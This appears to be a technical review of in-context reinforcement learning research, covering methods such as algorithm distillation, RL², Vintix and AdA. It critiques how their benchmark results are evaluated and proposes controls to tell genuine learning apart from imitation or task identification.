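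The training objective probably accounts for most of this gain, because the data and the transformer were the same and Tarasov and colleagues spent more effort tuning AD than tuning its rivals. But the Q-learning networks received extra inputs marking the end of each episode and the current step within it, which might have contributed. They also always took the action with the highest estimated value, so if AD sampled its actions, as it did in Laskin and colleagues' work, part of the gap could come from their less random behaviour. The percentages are relative to AD, so they don't show that any of the networks beat the demonstrator.

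#### Weighted imitation

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* introduces the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT), which imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones. It first trains networks to estimate each action's advantage A, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the demonstrator's average behaviour in the same situation. It then trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions, weighting each by exp(A/η), where the constant η controls how strongly the weights favour good actions.

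In the ten-move example, weighting would produce a similar gain to voting. Suppose the right action's advantage is 1 higher than that of the wrong ones, and η is 1. The right action then gets 2.72 times the weight of the others, and the copy's probability of choosing it rises from 0.84 to about 0.93. Even if the copy samples its actions, its chance of finishing without an error rises from 17% to about 51%. Unlike voting, weighting can also correct a bad habit, provided the data sometimes contain the better action.

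In the paper's 10 by 10 Dark Room, the demonstrator mixed optimal and random moves so that its average reward was below 30% of the optimum. Over 40 episodes on new goals, DIT started below AD and DPT and then overtook both. The useful control, the same network trained on the same data without the weights, did poorly, so the gain came from the weighting.

Here too the demonstrator was an optimal policy with noise, so it would be worth adding a control that always takes the unweighted network's most probable action. The paper's robot-control experiments are better evidence that weighting does more than remove noise, because their data came from the learning histories of a reinforcement learning algorithm, whose mistakes are unlikely to be purely random. DIT beat the unweighted version in every test.

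#### Planning with a learned model

Son and colleagues train a transformer to predict the next observation, the reward and the return still to come, as well as the next action. At test time, the network proposes several actions and predicts the outcome of each. A search program then picks the action with the highest predicted return. In some environments, it searches several steps ahead and keeps only the ten most promising sequences.

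The table shows success rates (%) on five robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with new object and goal positions. IDT (In-context Decision Transformer) is a variant of AD that predicts high-level decisions, each guiding several actions. PPO and SAC are the reinforcement learning algorithms that produced the learning histories.

| Method | Source | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg | Average |
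| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AD | PPO | 86 | 88 | 96 | 67 | 73 | 82 |
| AD with planning | PPO | 84 | 87 | 97 | 71 | 83 | 84 |
| IDT | PPO | 100 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 76 | 92 |
| IDT with planning | PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 97 |
| IDT | SAC | 85 | 65 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 34 |
| IDT with planning | SAC | 85 | 69 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 36 |

Planning added two points to AD's average and five to IDT's. To find out why, Son and colleagues trained the network to make the extra predictions but did not use them for planning. In both Dark Room and the reaching task, performance fell to about the level of the methods without planning. The gain therefore came from the planning rather than the extra training.

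People wrote the search program, so the network did not learn what the search contributes. The search relies on the network's predictions, which became more accurate as the context grew. This is improvement with experience, but a network that identified a familiar task would also predict better with more context.

Changing the source had a far larger effect than planning did. IDT with planning fell from 97% to 36% when SAC histories replaced PPO histories. Son and colleagues had not tuned SAC for these tasks and warn that the figures may underestimate what SAC can do. The drop is still strong evidence that the demonstrator limited these networks. Planning let them depart from a poor source, but it recovered only two points.

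#### A Bayesian update with an exploration rule

In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026) design more of the learning procedure by hand. Their method, SPICE, trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and uses the spread of their estimates to measure uncertainty. At test time, it updates the estimates by Bayesian inference on the evidence in the context. It then favours actions whose value could plausibly be high, so it tries actions it is unsure about.

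Berkes and colleagues prove that SPICE's losses from exploring grow at the best possible rate, even if all its training data came from poor policies. In theory, then, SPICE breaks the demonstrator ceiling. But people designed its update and exploration rule, which are learning procedures like the gradient step in MAML. Training supplies their starting point, so the proof is evidence about the design rather than about what a network can learn from learning histories. To measure what training contributed, researchers could run the same update and exploration rule from uninformative starting estimates.

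### Controls for a claim to beat the demonstrator

The most important control is a majority-vote copy of the demonstrator with no memory. To build it, researchers can run the demonstrator many times on the test task, record its most common action in each position, and make a policy that always takes that action. Without memory, this policy cannot learn during the test, so its return shows how much can be gained by removing random mistakes alone. For the grids in noise distillation, the copy would be the program without the noise. If a network beats the demonstrator but not this copy, its score is no evidence that it learned to improve on the demonstrator.

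The network and the demonstrator should also choose actions the same way. If the network takes its most probable action while the demonstrator samples, the comparison favours the network before either has learned anything. Testing each agent with both methods would show how much of the gap comes from sampling.

The average policy in a network's data is too easy to beat, because learning histories start with poor episodes. The network should be compared with the best policy instead. The policy with the highest recorded return was probably also lucky, so that return will overestimate how good it is. Researchers should pick the best policy on one set of episodes and measure its return on another.

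Claims about learning speed should compare AD and the source algorithm after equal experience, counting the episodes of every parallel copy and any episodes that researchers dropped from the histories. Even then, the source starts each task from scratch, while AD has already trained on thousands of similar tasks, which very likely helps. A fairer baseline would also use what the tasks have in common, as RL² and a hand-coded lookup rule do.

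Matching or beating a teacher on familiar tasks does not guarantee matching it on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained student language models to imitate teacher models on text the students had generated. On mathematics problems like those in training, the students reached between 96% and 103% of their teachers' scores, so at least one passed the demonstrator ceiling. On harder problems, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from, a loss that their scores on familiar problems did not reveal. The training changed the students' weights, so these results are not about in-context learning.

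### Why optimal labels remove the ceiling

The ceiling test does not work for methods like DPT, which take their labels from an optimal policy even when their contexts come from a random one. Those labels trained DPT to make its large gains over the behaviour in its context. It cannot outperform the optimal policy, because no policy can earn more reward.

Learning speed is no better as a test for DPT, because the optimal policy that supplies its training actions already knows the task and never explores, so there is no demonstrated learning curve to beat. Lin and colleagues show that training on optimal actions leads to Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, which Lee and colleagues proved for DPT. The algorithm that produced the contexts can perform poorly, though a better one may reduce the amount of data needed.

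If the labels come from trained agents instead, the ceiling is those agents' performance, which a network could in principle exceed, and the same controls apply. If the labels are optimal, only tests on tasks unlike those in training can show whether the network has learned more than how to identify a familiar task and act on it.

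## Tests on new goals, new dynamics and new kinds of task

When an agent succeeds on a new task, how much that shows depends on what the researchers changed. The table orders these changes from smallest to largest.

| What is new | What a success can rule out | What could still succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal, among the training goals | A stored route for each goal | The lookup rule, or a copy of the source's pace |
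| The goal, outside the training region | Choosing among the training goals | The lookup rule, if the agent searches widely enough |
| Which rewards are likely | A fixed preference for whatever usually paid in training | Task identification, if training included the unlikely cases |
| Physical parameters, such as gravity | A fixed sequence of moves | A policy that works without adapting |
| The set of actions | Any stored sequence of actions | The lookup rule, once the agent knows what each action does |
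| The kind of task | Choosing among the training tasks | A combination of stored skills |
| The domain | Skills specific to the training domains | A general learning procedure |

A larger change is not always harder for the agent. The agent may handle slightly stronger gravity without adapting, but it has to search for a new goal even in a familiar room.

### Goals outside the training region

AD finds held-out goals in Dark Room, but so would an agent that followed the lookup rule of returning to a rewarded square. A goal outside the training region is a harder test, because an agent that copied its demonstrator's way of searching may never search there.

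In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran such tests with a safety constraint. Each action can bring a cost as well as a reward, and the total cost of an episode must stay within a budget. The goals and obstacles are hidden, and their positions shift between training and test. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) describes versions in which the goals and obstacles lie towards the centre in training and towards the edge at test.

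Moeini and colleagues trained one version of AD on the learning histories of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm and another on optimal behaviour with added noise. The version trained on noisy optimal behaviour failed to adapt out of distribution, while the other did better. Zisman and colleagues had found the two kinds of data about equally good for held-out goals in grid rooms. The new result is therefore some of the best evidence that a network can learn something from real learning histories that it doesn't learn from synthetic ones.

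That something may be variety, which is how Moeini and colleagues explain the failure. A noisy expert mostly stays near the route to its goal, while an untrained agent probably wanders over more of the room. A useful control would use noisy data that covers the room as widely as the learning histories do.

Although AD did better than the noise-trained version, it still performed poorly on some tasks. Kwon and colleagues report that in earlier evaluations AD rarely reached the goal in a task where the agent steers a car. In two running tasks with a hidden speed limit, its return stayed below zero in every episode.

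They therefore replaced the learning histories with records of a two-phase teacher. The teacher searches until it receives its first reward (or, in the running tasks, its first cost), and then an expert uses what it found. In the grid room, the expert takes the shortest known path on which it has seen no cost, so the teacher follows a cautious version of the lookup rule. Unlike the program behind noise distillation, this teacher does not know where the goal is, and its moves depend on what it has observed.

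Varying the teacher's budget across histories raised the return and lowered the cost in the grid room and in one of the running tasks. This shows that the variety of the data matters, but the network was copying a search rule that people wrote.

Kwon and colleagues also adjust the trained policy π at test time:

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λ ĉ(a))

Here ĉ(a) is the predicted cost of action a. The penalty λ starts at 0, rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. Compared with plain AD, the adjustment lowered the average cost in all five environments but also lowered the average final return in four. The rule for changing λ is a hand-written learning procedure, so the lower costs are not evidence of what the network learned.

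If an agent fails to find goals at the edge, researchers can check why by adding one successful visit to its context. If the agent then returns to the goal, it can use a reward but did not search widely enough to find one.

### Goals that move at every reset

A benchmark can also prevent an agent from learning a goal across episodes. *Vintix* and two earlier agents used versions of the Meta-World robot-arm tasks in which the goal moved every time the environment reset. Learning where the goal was in one episode didn't help the agent in the next, so any improvement across episodes had to come from something else, such as identifying the task. The moving goals also gave the network many more goal positions to train on, so a test goal was more likely to be close to one of them.

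*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by keeping each goal fixed for a whole run and using different goals for training and testing. Running the same network with both fixed and moving goals would be even more informative, since the difference in return would measure how much the network learned about the goal.

Their agent is a large Decision-Pretrained Transformer, trained on 209 tasks in ten domains. On new goals for the 45 Meta-World training tasks, starting from an empty context, it reached 85% of demonstrator performance. (This and the other percentages for the two Vintix agents are normalised returns, so 0% is a random policy and 100% is the demonstrator.)

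The 85% is an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. The agent scored 20% or less on nine of the 45 tasks, all of which fall in the discarded lowest quarter. The plain average of the 45 scores is about 71%. With expert demonstrations in its context, the agent reached about 100% on all 45 tasks, so it could perform the nine it had failed but hadn't worked out what to do from its own rewards. Reporting the plain average and the number of tasks solved would have revealed these failures.

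### The reversed bandit

Laskin and colleagues also changed which arms were likely to give higher rewards in a slot-machine problem with ten arms and 100 pulls. The rewards favoured odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and even-numbered arms 95% of the time at test. The source algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks as UCB pulls it more often, so UCB tries every arm but soon concentrates on the good ones.

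The scores are scaled so that random choice gets 0 and UCB gets 1. On the familiar version, AD and RL² both learned reliably, while ED did better than random choice but worse than AD and RL². On the reversed version, AD did nearly as well as UCB, but RL² and ED failed to solve the problem.

AD had therefore learned more than a preference for odd-numbered arms. Task identification is harder to rule out. Suppose that one arm gives a reward on 90% of pulls and the others on 10%, and that the good arm was odd-numbered in 95% of training tasks. An ideal identifier starts with a probability of 19% for each odd-numbered arm and 1% for each even-numbered one. Each unrewarded pull makes an arm nine times less likely to be the good one, relative to untried arms. After two such pulls on each odd-numbered arm, any even-numbered arm is about four times as likely to be the good one as any odd-numbered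 arm. This uses ten of the identifier's 100 pulls, so it could still get a high score.

RL² still failed, probably because it trained on reward, and learning what to do when even-numbered arms give reward would have added little to its training reward. UCB tries all the arms, so AD's training data included examples of exploring the even-numbered ones. The bandit result is therefore better evidence than the Dark Room result that AD copied something from its source algorithm.

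But the ten-armed bandit is a simple task. The agent needs only 20 numbers to choose well, the number of pulls and the total reward for each arm, and its choices never change the situation it faces. The result supports the claim that a network can copy a simple exploration rule and still use it when the odds change, but it is little evidence about tasks that need a sequence of correct actions or have new rules. A stricter bandit test would have no rewards for even-numbered arms during training.

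### New physical parameters

*Vintix* trained an agent on 87 tasks in four domains, using AD on noise-distilled data. One domain has 11 simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At test time, the researchers raised the viscosity from 0 to 0.05 or 0.1 and changed gravity by 10% in either direction, without telling the agent. In another domain, the Industrial Benchmark, the agent controls a simulated plant whose behaviour depends on a number called the setpoint. Training used setpoints from 0 to 75, and the tests used 80 to 100.

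The agent started from an empty context and came close to the demonstrator in both domains, reaching 96% to 98% at the new setpoints. In MuJoCo, it needed more episodes to do so than under the training physics.

The agent's return could rise under slightly different gravity even if the agent did not adapt to the new physics. Noise-distilled data always progresses from random to expert behaviour, and a network that copied this progression would also improve. The researchers trained a version without rewards and tested it on the training tasks. On Meta-World, it improved more slowly than the version with rewards and reached a lower final level. Rewards therefore helped, but some of the improvement seems not to have depended on them.

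A policy that never adapts may also do well. Polubarov and colleagues repeated the MuJoCo test with the same changes and reported the demonstrators' scores, apparently without retraining them for the new physics. For eight of the 11 bodies, the demonstrator's score changed by less than 6%, so a policy that accurately copied its usual behaviour would have passed the test.

The opposite problem arose with the inverted pendulum, where a cart has to balance a pole. The demonstrator's return fell from 1,000 under normal physics to 222 under the changed physics. The agent's score of 80% is relative to the lower figure, so its return was only about 179. A good learner could almost certainly have done much better than the demonstrator. A fairer scale would have the original demonstrator at the bottom and one retrained under the new physics at the top.

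High scores in the first episode are another warning sign. In MuJoCo and three other domains, Vintix II already scored close to the demonstrator in its first episode on the training tasks. The network has separate input and output layers for each format of observations and actions. Most of the MuJoCo bodies have different numbers of sensors and joints, so the agent can usually identify its body from the format alone.

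Researchers can measure learning across episodes by comparing the normal agent with a copy whose memory they erase after every episode. If the two do equally well, the earlier episodes contributed nothing.

### New sets of actions

An ordinary network has one output for each action, so it cannot use an action that was absent from training. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit with Headless-AD, a version of AD. It represents each action by a random code and gives the network the codes of the available actions. The network outputs a code, and the agent takes the action whose code is closest. In bandits and a grid world, Headless-AD could use sets of actions that were absent from training.

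The codes are random, so the network has to learn from its context what each action does. This makes the test close to swapping "left" and "right" in Dark Room, and an agent that replayed a stored sequence of actions would fail. But the grid-world task is still to find a goal and return to it, so an agent could pass by learning what the actions do and then following the lookup rule.

The two Vintix agents can't attempt this test. In Bi-DexHands, a set of tasks for two simulated robot hands, one of the five test tasks has a format that does not occur in training. The researchers score it as 0, the level of a random policy. (The detailed results in *Vintix* list 95% for this task, which is presumably an error.)

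### New kinds of task

The agent in *Vintix* could not yet handle significantly new tasks. The paper shows one successful run and one failure from each of two domains, Meta-World and Bi-DexHands. In the successful Meta-World run, the agent scored 47% at unlocking a door, but it averaged 21% on that task. In the successful Bi-DexHands run, its score stayed at about 31% of demonstrator performance. An agent that learned from reward should have improved, so this flat score suggests that familiar behaviour happened to be partly useful.

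Vintix II used the same training tasks in these two domains and added 122 tasks from six other domains. The table compares the two agents on the new tasks, in per cent. The figures for Vintix II are rounded to the nearest ten.

| New task | *Vintix*, empty context | Vintix II, empty context | Vintix II, with demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock a door (Meta-World) | 35 | 60 | 100 |
| Unlock a door (Meta-World) | 21 | 20 | 90 |
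| Insert a hand (Meta-World) | 19 | 10 | 100 |
| Pick from a bin (Meta-World) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Close a box (Meta-World) | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a door inward (Bi-DexHands) | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Open a door outward (Bi-DexHands) | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Handle a kettle (Bi-DexHands) | −99 | −100 | 0 |
| Close a door outward (Bi-DexHands) | −127 | −130 | −120 |

The second agent did clearly better than the first on only one of the nine tasks when starting from an empty context. The comparison is rough because the Meta-World goals moved at every reset for the first agent and the two networks differ in size and training method. Still, adding tasks from other domains, which more than doubled the number of training tasks, did not give the second agent a general ability to learn new manipulation tasks from reward.

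Two of the scores are far below those of a random policy. The training tasks include closing a door inward, so the agent may be applying that behaviour to a door that closes outward. If so, it has misidentified the task and continues the same behaviour even when the rewards stay low.

Polubarov and colleagues point out that other researchers consider adaptation to these Meta-World tasks unrealistic without extra information. The failures are also weak evidence that the agent lacks a slow learning procedure, because its context holds only 4,096 steps, whereas some Bi-DexHands demonstrators still behaved erratically after more than 1.5 billion steps of training. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm limited to the same few thousand steps would be a fairer comparison. If it learned nothing either, the test would be too short to detect a slow learner.

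### Demonstrations in the prompt

The best-known results of Vintix II come from a different test, in which the researchers filled the agent's context with up to 2,500 steps of expert behaviour on the new task and kept it fixed. With this help, the agent reached 102% of demonstrator performance in MetaDrive (driving), 78% in CityLearn (energy use in buildings), 92% in SinerGym (heating and cooling) and 100% in ControlGym (control-engineering problems).

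This test measures imitation. The prompt contains good actions for many situations, so the agent can look for a similar situation and do what the expert did. The agent cannot learn from its own actions and rewards because they never enter the context. In the table above, demonstrations raised the score for inserting a hand from 10% to 100%, and nearly all of that gain must come from the expert's behaviour.

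Polubarov and colleagues describe this ability as in-context imitation. They found that the agent's predicted actions became less varied as the number of demonstrated steps rose from 0 to 500, as expected under posterior sampling. But an imitator would also become more certain with more examples to copy. Removing the rewards from the prompt would be a simple test for imitation, because an imitator should do equally well without them.

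An empty context tests learning from reward, since the agent has only its own experience. The agent's unweighted average score across tasks was about 98% in MetaDrive, 80% in CityLearn and 79% in SinerGym. In ControlGym, it scored 100% on two of the three new tasks and −450% on the third. In MetaDrive and CityLearn, the agent did about as well with nothing to imitate. But a high score from an empty context does not by itself show learning either, because the agent may have performed well from the start.

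Polubarov and colleagues found that the two conditions gave similar results in eight of the ten domains. In two of the eight, Kinetix (two-dimensional physics puzzles) and HumEnv (movements of a simulated human body), the agent failed most new tasks in both conditions, so the similar scores there do not show that it learned from its own rewards as well as from an expert. The researchers conclude that the agent's ability to explore at test time is still limited.

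### When new tasks resemble the training tasks

The 46 held-out tasks of Vintix II vary widely in how new they are. The table shows how they differ from the training tasks and on how many the agent reached at least 80% of demonstrator performance, starting from an empty context. It omits the MuJoCo variations, which are not among the 46.

| Domain | What differs from training | Held-out tasks | Tasks at 80% or more |
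| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial Benchmark | Setpoint | 5 | 5 |
| CityLearn | Month of the year | 4 | 4 |
| MetaDrive | Road layout | 4 | 4 |
| SinerGym | Weather | 11 | 7 |
| ControlGym | System to control | 3 | 2 |
| Kinetix | Machine and objective | 6 | 1 |
| Meta-World | Manipulation task | 5 | 0 |
| Bi-DexHands | Manipulation task | 5 | 0 |
| HumEnv | Pose or movement | 3 | 0 |

In the first five domains, the agent solved 22 of 27 tasks, most of which were variations on a familiar one. In the other four, where the new tasks usually require different behaviour, it solved one of 19. The one it solved, a hard arm-control puzzle in Kinetix, closely resembles three of the training tasks. The ControlGym task with the score of −450% uses an equation that did not appear in training, while the two tasks it solved there involve a new aircraft and a new cable of kinds that did.

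The failures in Kinetix are more informative than those in HumEnv. In Kinetix, the agent reached 80% on 35 of the 42 training tasks, so its poor results on new tasks reflect difficulty with novelty. In HumEnv, the agent scored below 50% on seven of the 12 training tasks, so it may have failed the new ones because it controls the body badly, whether or not it can learn from reward.

To see how much adaptation a held-out task requires, researchers could run each compatible training task's demonstrator on it and record the best score as a baseline. For example, the demonstrator for setpoint 75 may already do well at setpoint 80. Only a score above this baseline would need an explanation beyond reusing the most suitable stored behaviour.

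The range of raw scores also affects how to interpret a normalized score. On the new aircraft task in ControlGym, a random policy scores −67,000 and the demonstrator −0.5. A controller that scored −670 would get a normalized score of 99%, even though its penalty would be more than 1,000 times the demonstrator's. On such a task, a normalized score near 100% may mean only that the agent kept the system stable.

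### New domains

Neither Vintix agent has input or output layers for a domain with an unfamiliar format, so neither can transfer to one. Polubarov and colleagues list this as an open problem. Kirsch and colleagues' network came closer to such a transfer when it went from scrambled digits to pictures of clothing, but it made predictions and did not have to explore.

A comparable test for in-context reinforcement learning would need a common format for very different tasks. For example, researchers could train an agent on navigation and test it on balancing a pole, with random action codes and scrambled observations in both tasks. Stored routes and motor skills would not help the agent balance the pole. The lookup rule would not help either, because the task has no rewarded place to return to.

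## Agents trained on reward, with no demonstrator to copy

A network that learns from its own rewards has no record of another agent's improvement to imitate, so copying cannot explain a rising return, though task identification still can. Two groups published the best-known method of this kind in November 2016. *Learning to reinforcement learn* calls it deep meta-reinforcement learning, but it is usually called RL², after the paper by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016).

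### How RL² works

RL² trains a recurrent network in runs of several episodes:

1. The researchers draw a task at random, such as a maze with a hidden target, and clear the network's memory.
2. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its previous action, the reward for that action and a signal if an episode has just ended. It updates its memory and chooses an action.
3. When an episode ends, the agent goes back to the start, but the maze, the target and the network's memory stay the same.
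4. After a fixed number of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights, and the next run begins with a new task and an empty memory.

The weights θ are adjusted to maximise

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where r is the reward, γ slightly reduces the weight of later rewards, and E averages over tasks. The sum covers every step of every episode in the run. A long search in the first episode therefore pays off if it lets the agent walk straight to the target in the second. At test time the weights stay frozen, and only the memory changes.

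Duan and colleagues trained an agent on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each. In new mazes of the same size, its successful routes took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. In larger mazes than any in training, they averaged 180 steps and then 152. The agent had learned to use the first episode, though it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. When the researchers let it continue for three more episodes in the small mazes, its routes became slightly longer again. As in Dark Room, remembering the target's location is enough to produce the gain.

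An agent trained on reward has no demonstrator whose learning speed it could copy. *AMAGO* (2023) describes a transformer trained on reward and contrasts its fast adaptation with algorithm distillation, which converged at about the speed of the agents that generated its training data.

### Bandits and the greedy baseline

Duan and colleagues also trained networks on slot-machine problems in which each arm pays 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table compares the networks' total rewards on new problems with those of known methods. The greedy method always pulls the arm with the highest estimated payout so far. UCB1 is a version of UCB, and the Gittins index is the Bayes-optimal method for an endless problem in which later rewards count for less.

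| Problem | Random | Greedy | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 402.8 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With only ten pulls, the greedy method does almost as well as the others, so RL²'s good score is no evidence that it learned to explore. The longer problems are more informative. With 50 arms, RL² earned 36 more than the greedy method but 25 less than Gittins. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate Gittins, it did as well as Gittins, so this kind of network can carry out a better procedure than the one RL² learned from reward.

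### Withholding the reward and changing the memory

An agent that learns from reward should fail without it. *Learning to reinforcement learn* describes this control on several tasks. With only the reward input removed, performance fell to chance, even on the easiest bandit. This rules out a fixed strategy that does well whatever happens, but not task identification, because an agent that identifies the task also needs the rewards to find out which arm is good.

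Researchers can also interfere with the agent's memory. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained an agent that keeps up to 32 recent steps in full and condenses everything earlier into a short summary. They tested it on new tasks, including Key-to-Door and mazes in which the agent must find out what each control does. Clearing the summary, or blocking the agent's access to it, removed the benefit of having one. Replacing it with the summary from another task steered the agent's behaviour towards that task.

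The swap is the more informative of these controls, for the same reason that examples from another task are a better test than an empty context. The result is good evidence that the agent acts on what the summary contains, but that may be only the position of a key or a code for a familiar task. In another of the paper's tests, the agent must remember a cue from the start of a long corridor, which requires memory but no learning from reward.

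### New probabilities, new images

A test task that never occurs in training can still be easy for an agent that only identifies which training task it faces. *Learning to reinforcement learn* includes an example with two arms whose reward probabilities add up to 100%. In one version of training, one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and tasks differed only in which arm was better. The trained network then did about as well on arms with 60% and 40% chances of reward as a network trained on those arms.

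An identifier that can only distinguish the two training tasks would do the same. It gives arm 1 a point for each reward from arm 1 and each failure of arm 2, gives arm 2 a point for each opposite result, and pulls the arm with more points. This rule is optimal when the arms' reward probabilities are 75% and 25%. It is still optimal at 60% and 40%, though it needs more pulls to find the better arm.

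The same identifier should do badly when the arms are independent. If one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 70%, an agent that starts on the worse arm gets mostly rewards, treats the other arm as bad, and stays. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent arms.

Even deliberate exploration can be task identification. In another experiment in the same paper, one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1, but the amount reveals which arm gives 5. Each run lasts five pulls. An agent that tries the ten arms one by one until it finds the good one earns 11 on average, while one that pulls the eleventh arm first earns about 20.6. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, which UCB and Thompson sampling are not designed to do. It had learned to give up reward for information,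 but the information only identified which of ten familiar tasks it faced.

Another experiment tested the agent on photographs from a set of 1,000 that were not used in training. In each run, the agent repeatedly chose between two photographs, only one of which earned a reward. A successful agent guessed on the first trial and picked the rewarded photograph on every later one. Since the photographs were new to it, the agent must have learned during the run which one was rewarded. It had to learn only this, because the rule that the same photograph earns the reward throughout a run was unchanged from training.

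### Did a learning algorithm arise spontaneously?

Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist and co-author of *Learning to reinforcement learn*, has argued that learning algorithms of this kind arise spontaneously whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and its training tasks share a structure. He and his colleagues proposed that something similar happens in the brain, with dopamine training a network in the prefrontal cortex that then learns by itself.

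Critics replied that the training objective rewards exactly this behavior. The best policy for a bandit must track past rewards and act on them, and reinforcement learning is supposed to find good policies. Such a network is therefore the expected result and should not much change anyone's view of what training tends to produce. The critics accepted that one could say the network had learned a learning algorithm, but argued that one could equally say it conditions its actions on its observations.

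Defenders of the account pointed out that experienced machine learning researchers had presented the result as a discovery, so it can't have been obvious to everyone. The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems. The inner algorithm arose spontaneously in the sense that nobody wrote it, but Duan and colleagues chose their objective so that the agent would have to adapt. They describe the setup as encouraging the agent to learn a fast reinforcement learning algorithm.

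The harder dispute was over whether the network searches or plans. This matters for the theory of mesa-optimisation, which concerns trained networks that run their own optimisation process. The best evidence for planning came from a two-step task in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. The agent chooses action A or B, each of which usually leads to a different place but sometimes leads to the other one, and one place gives a reward far more often. Suppose the agent takes A, ends up by chance in the place B usually leads to, and receives a reward. A simple learner would repeat A, whereas a planner would switch to B because B is more likely to lead back there. The network switched to B.

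But the layout never changed between runs, only which place gave more reward. The network could have stored a response for each of the two cases in its weights and used the rewards to choose between them. It would then appear to plan without looking ahead, so its behaviour on the training tasks cannot show whether it plans. The paper acknowledges that other interpretations are possible.

Botvinick's three conditions were also not enough. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), which he co-authored, used reward to train agents with memory in a game about improving stones with potions. The potions' effects change between runs but follow rules that an agent could learn. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects. The two trained agents scored 140 and 156, about the same as a program that uses potions at random until a stone reaches its highest value (146) and well below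 an ideal learner that knows the rules (284).

One of these agents scored 155 in a simplified version without images or movement, so poor vision or control cannot explain the failure. Training on the right objective did not reliably produce a good learner, which counts against both sides' assumptions. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a transformer that predicts the effects of actions, combined with a search program, scored significantly better on the simplified version, though people wrote the search program.

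### Larger collections of tasks

The Adaptive Agent (AdA) shows that training on reward can work in a much richer world. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it in XLand, a 3D environment with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The tasks have rules that may be hidden from the agent. For example, a purple cube may replace a yellow ball and a black cube when the two come close together. AdA keeps its memory when a task restarts for another trial, and each trial lasts at most 40 seconds.

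The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution. On the first trial, its score matched a control agent's whose training runs had each lasted one trial. With more trials, AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks. This gain must come from what AdA finds out during the test, because skills that transfer immediately already show up in the first trial.

"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" also compares AdA with a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. On one task, AdA came close to the copy's level after eight trials. This comparison shows how close AdA gets to the result of long practice. To test whether AdA learns better than fine-tuning does from the same few trials, researchers would have to fine-tune the copy on only those trials.

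AdA improved about as fast as human players did on thirty further tasks, which were written by hand and were less like the training tasks. One exception was a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. People solved it, but AdA did not. There are too many possible tasks for AdA to have stored a solution to each, but it may identify familiar kinds of rule and combine them. Its failure on the tool task fits that explanation, although a single task is weak evidence.

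AdA isn't a pure case of learning without a demonstrator either. For its first four billion training steps, it also learned to match the choices of a smaller teacher network. Without the teacher, a large network did much worse than a small one. The teacher had learned from reward, so the ability to adapt still came from reward, but AdA may have copied part of that ability from the teacher.

Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, trained transformers on many different tasks at once without telling them which task they faced. They describe adaptation openly as task inference. Their robot-arm results come only from the 45 training tasks of Meta-World. Their held-out tests compare an agent's first and second attempts:

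- On new levels of 16 video games, the agent did better on its second attempt, especially in games that showed it only part of the level.
- On new BabyAI tasks, which take place in grid rooms and come with written instructions, only a small set improved on the second attempt.

The instructions may explain the BabyAI result, since an agent that can read what to do has less to discover. The main experiments compare training objectives and do not test adaptation against fine-tuning, so they cannot show which of the two works better on new tasks.

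*METTA* (2026) reports that an agent with a different kind of memory generalised substantially better than RL² to Meta-World task families absent from training. Testing on new families is the right kind of test, but better movement skills could also raise the score, so it still needs the memory-erasing comparison described earlier.

### Learning the update rule instead

In RL² and AdA, the same weights hold both the learning procedure and whatever the network remembers about its training tasks. Other research separates the two by learning only the rule that updates an agent's weights. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes such a rule, DiscoRL.

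DiscoRL is a learning rule in the form of a neural network. It takes an agent's predictions and rewards and outputs targets towards which the agent should adjust its policy and predictions. The researchers trained many agents with the rule and adjusted it to increase the agents' rewards. They then gave the rule to new agents with random weights. One version, developed on 57 Atari games, also outperformed established algorithms such as PPO on ProcGen, a set of video games not used in its development.

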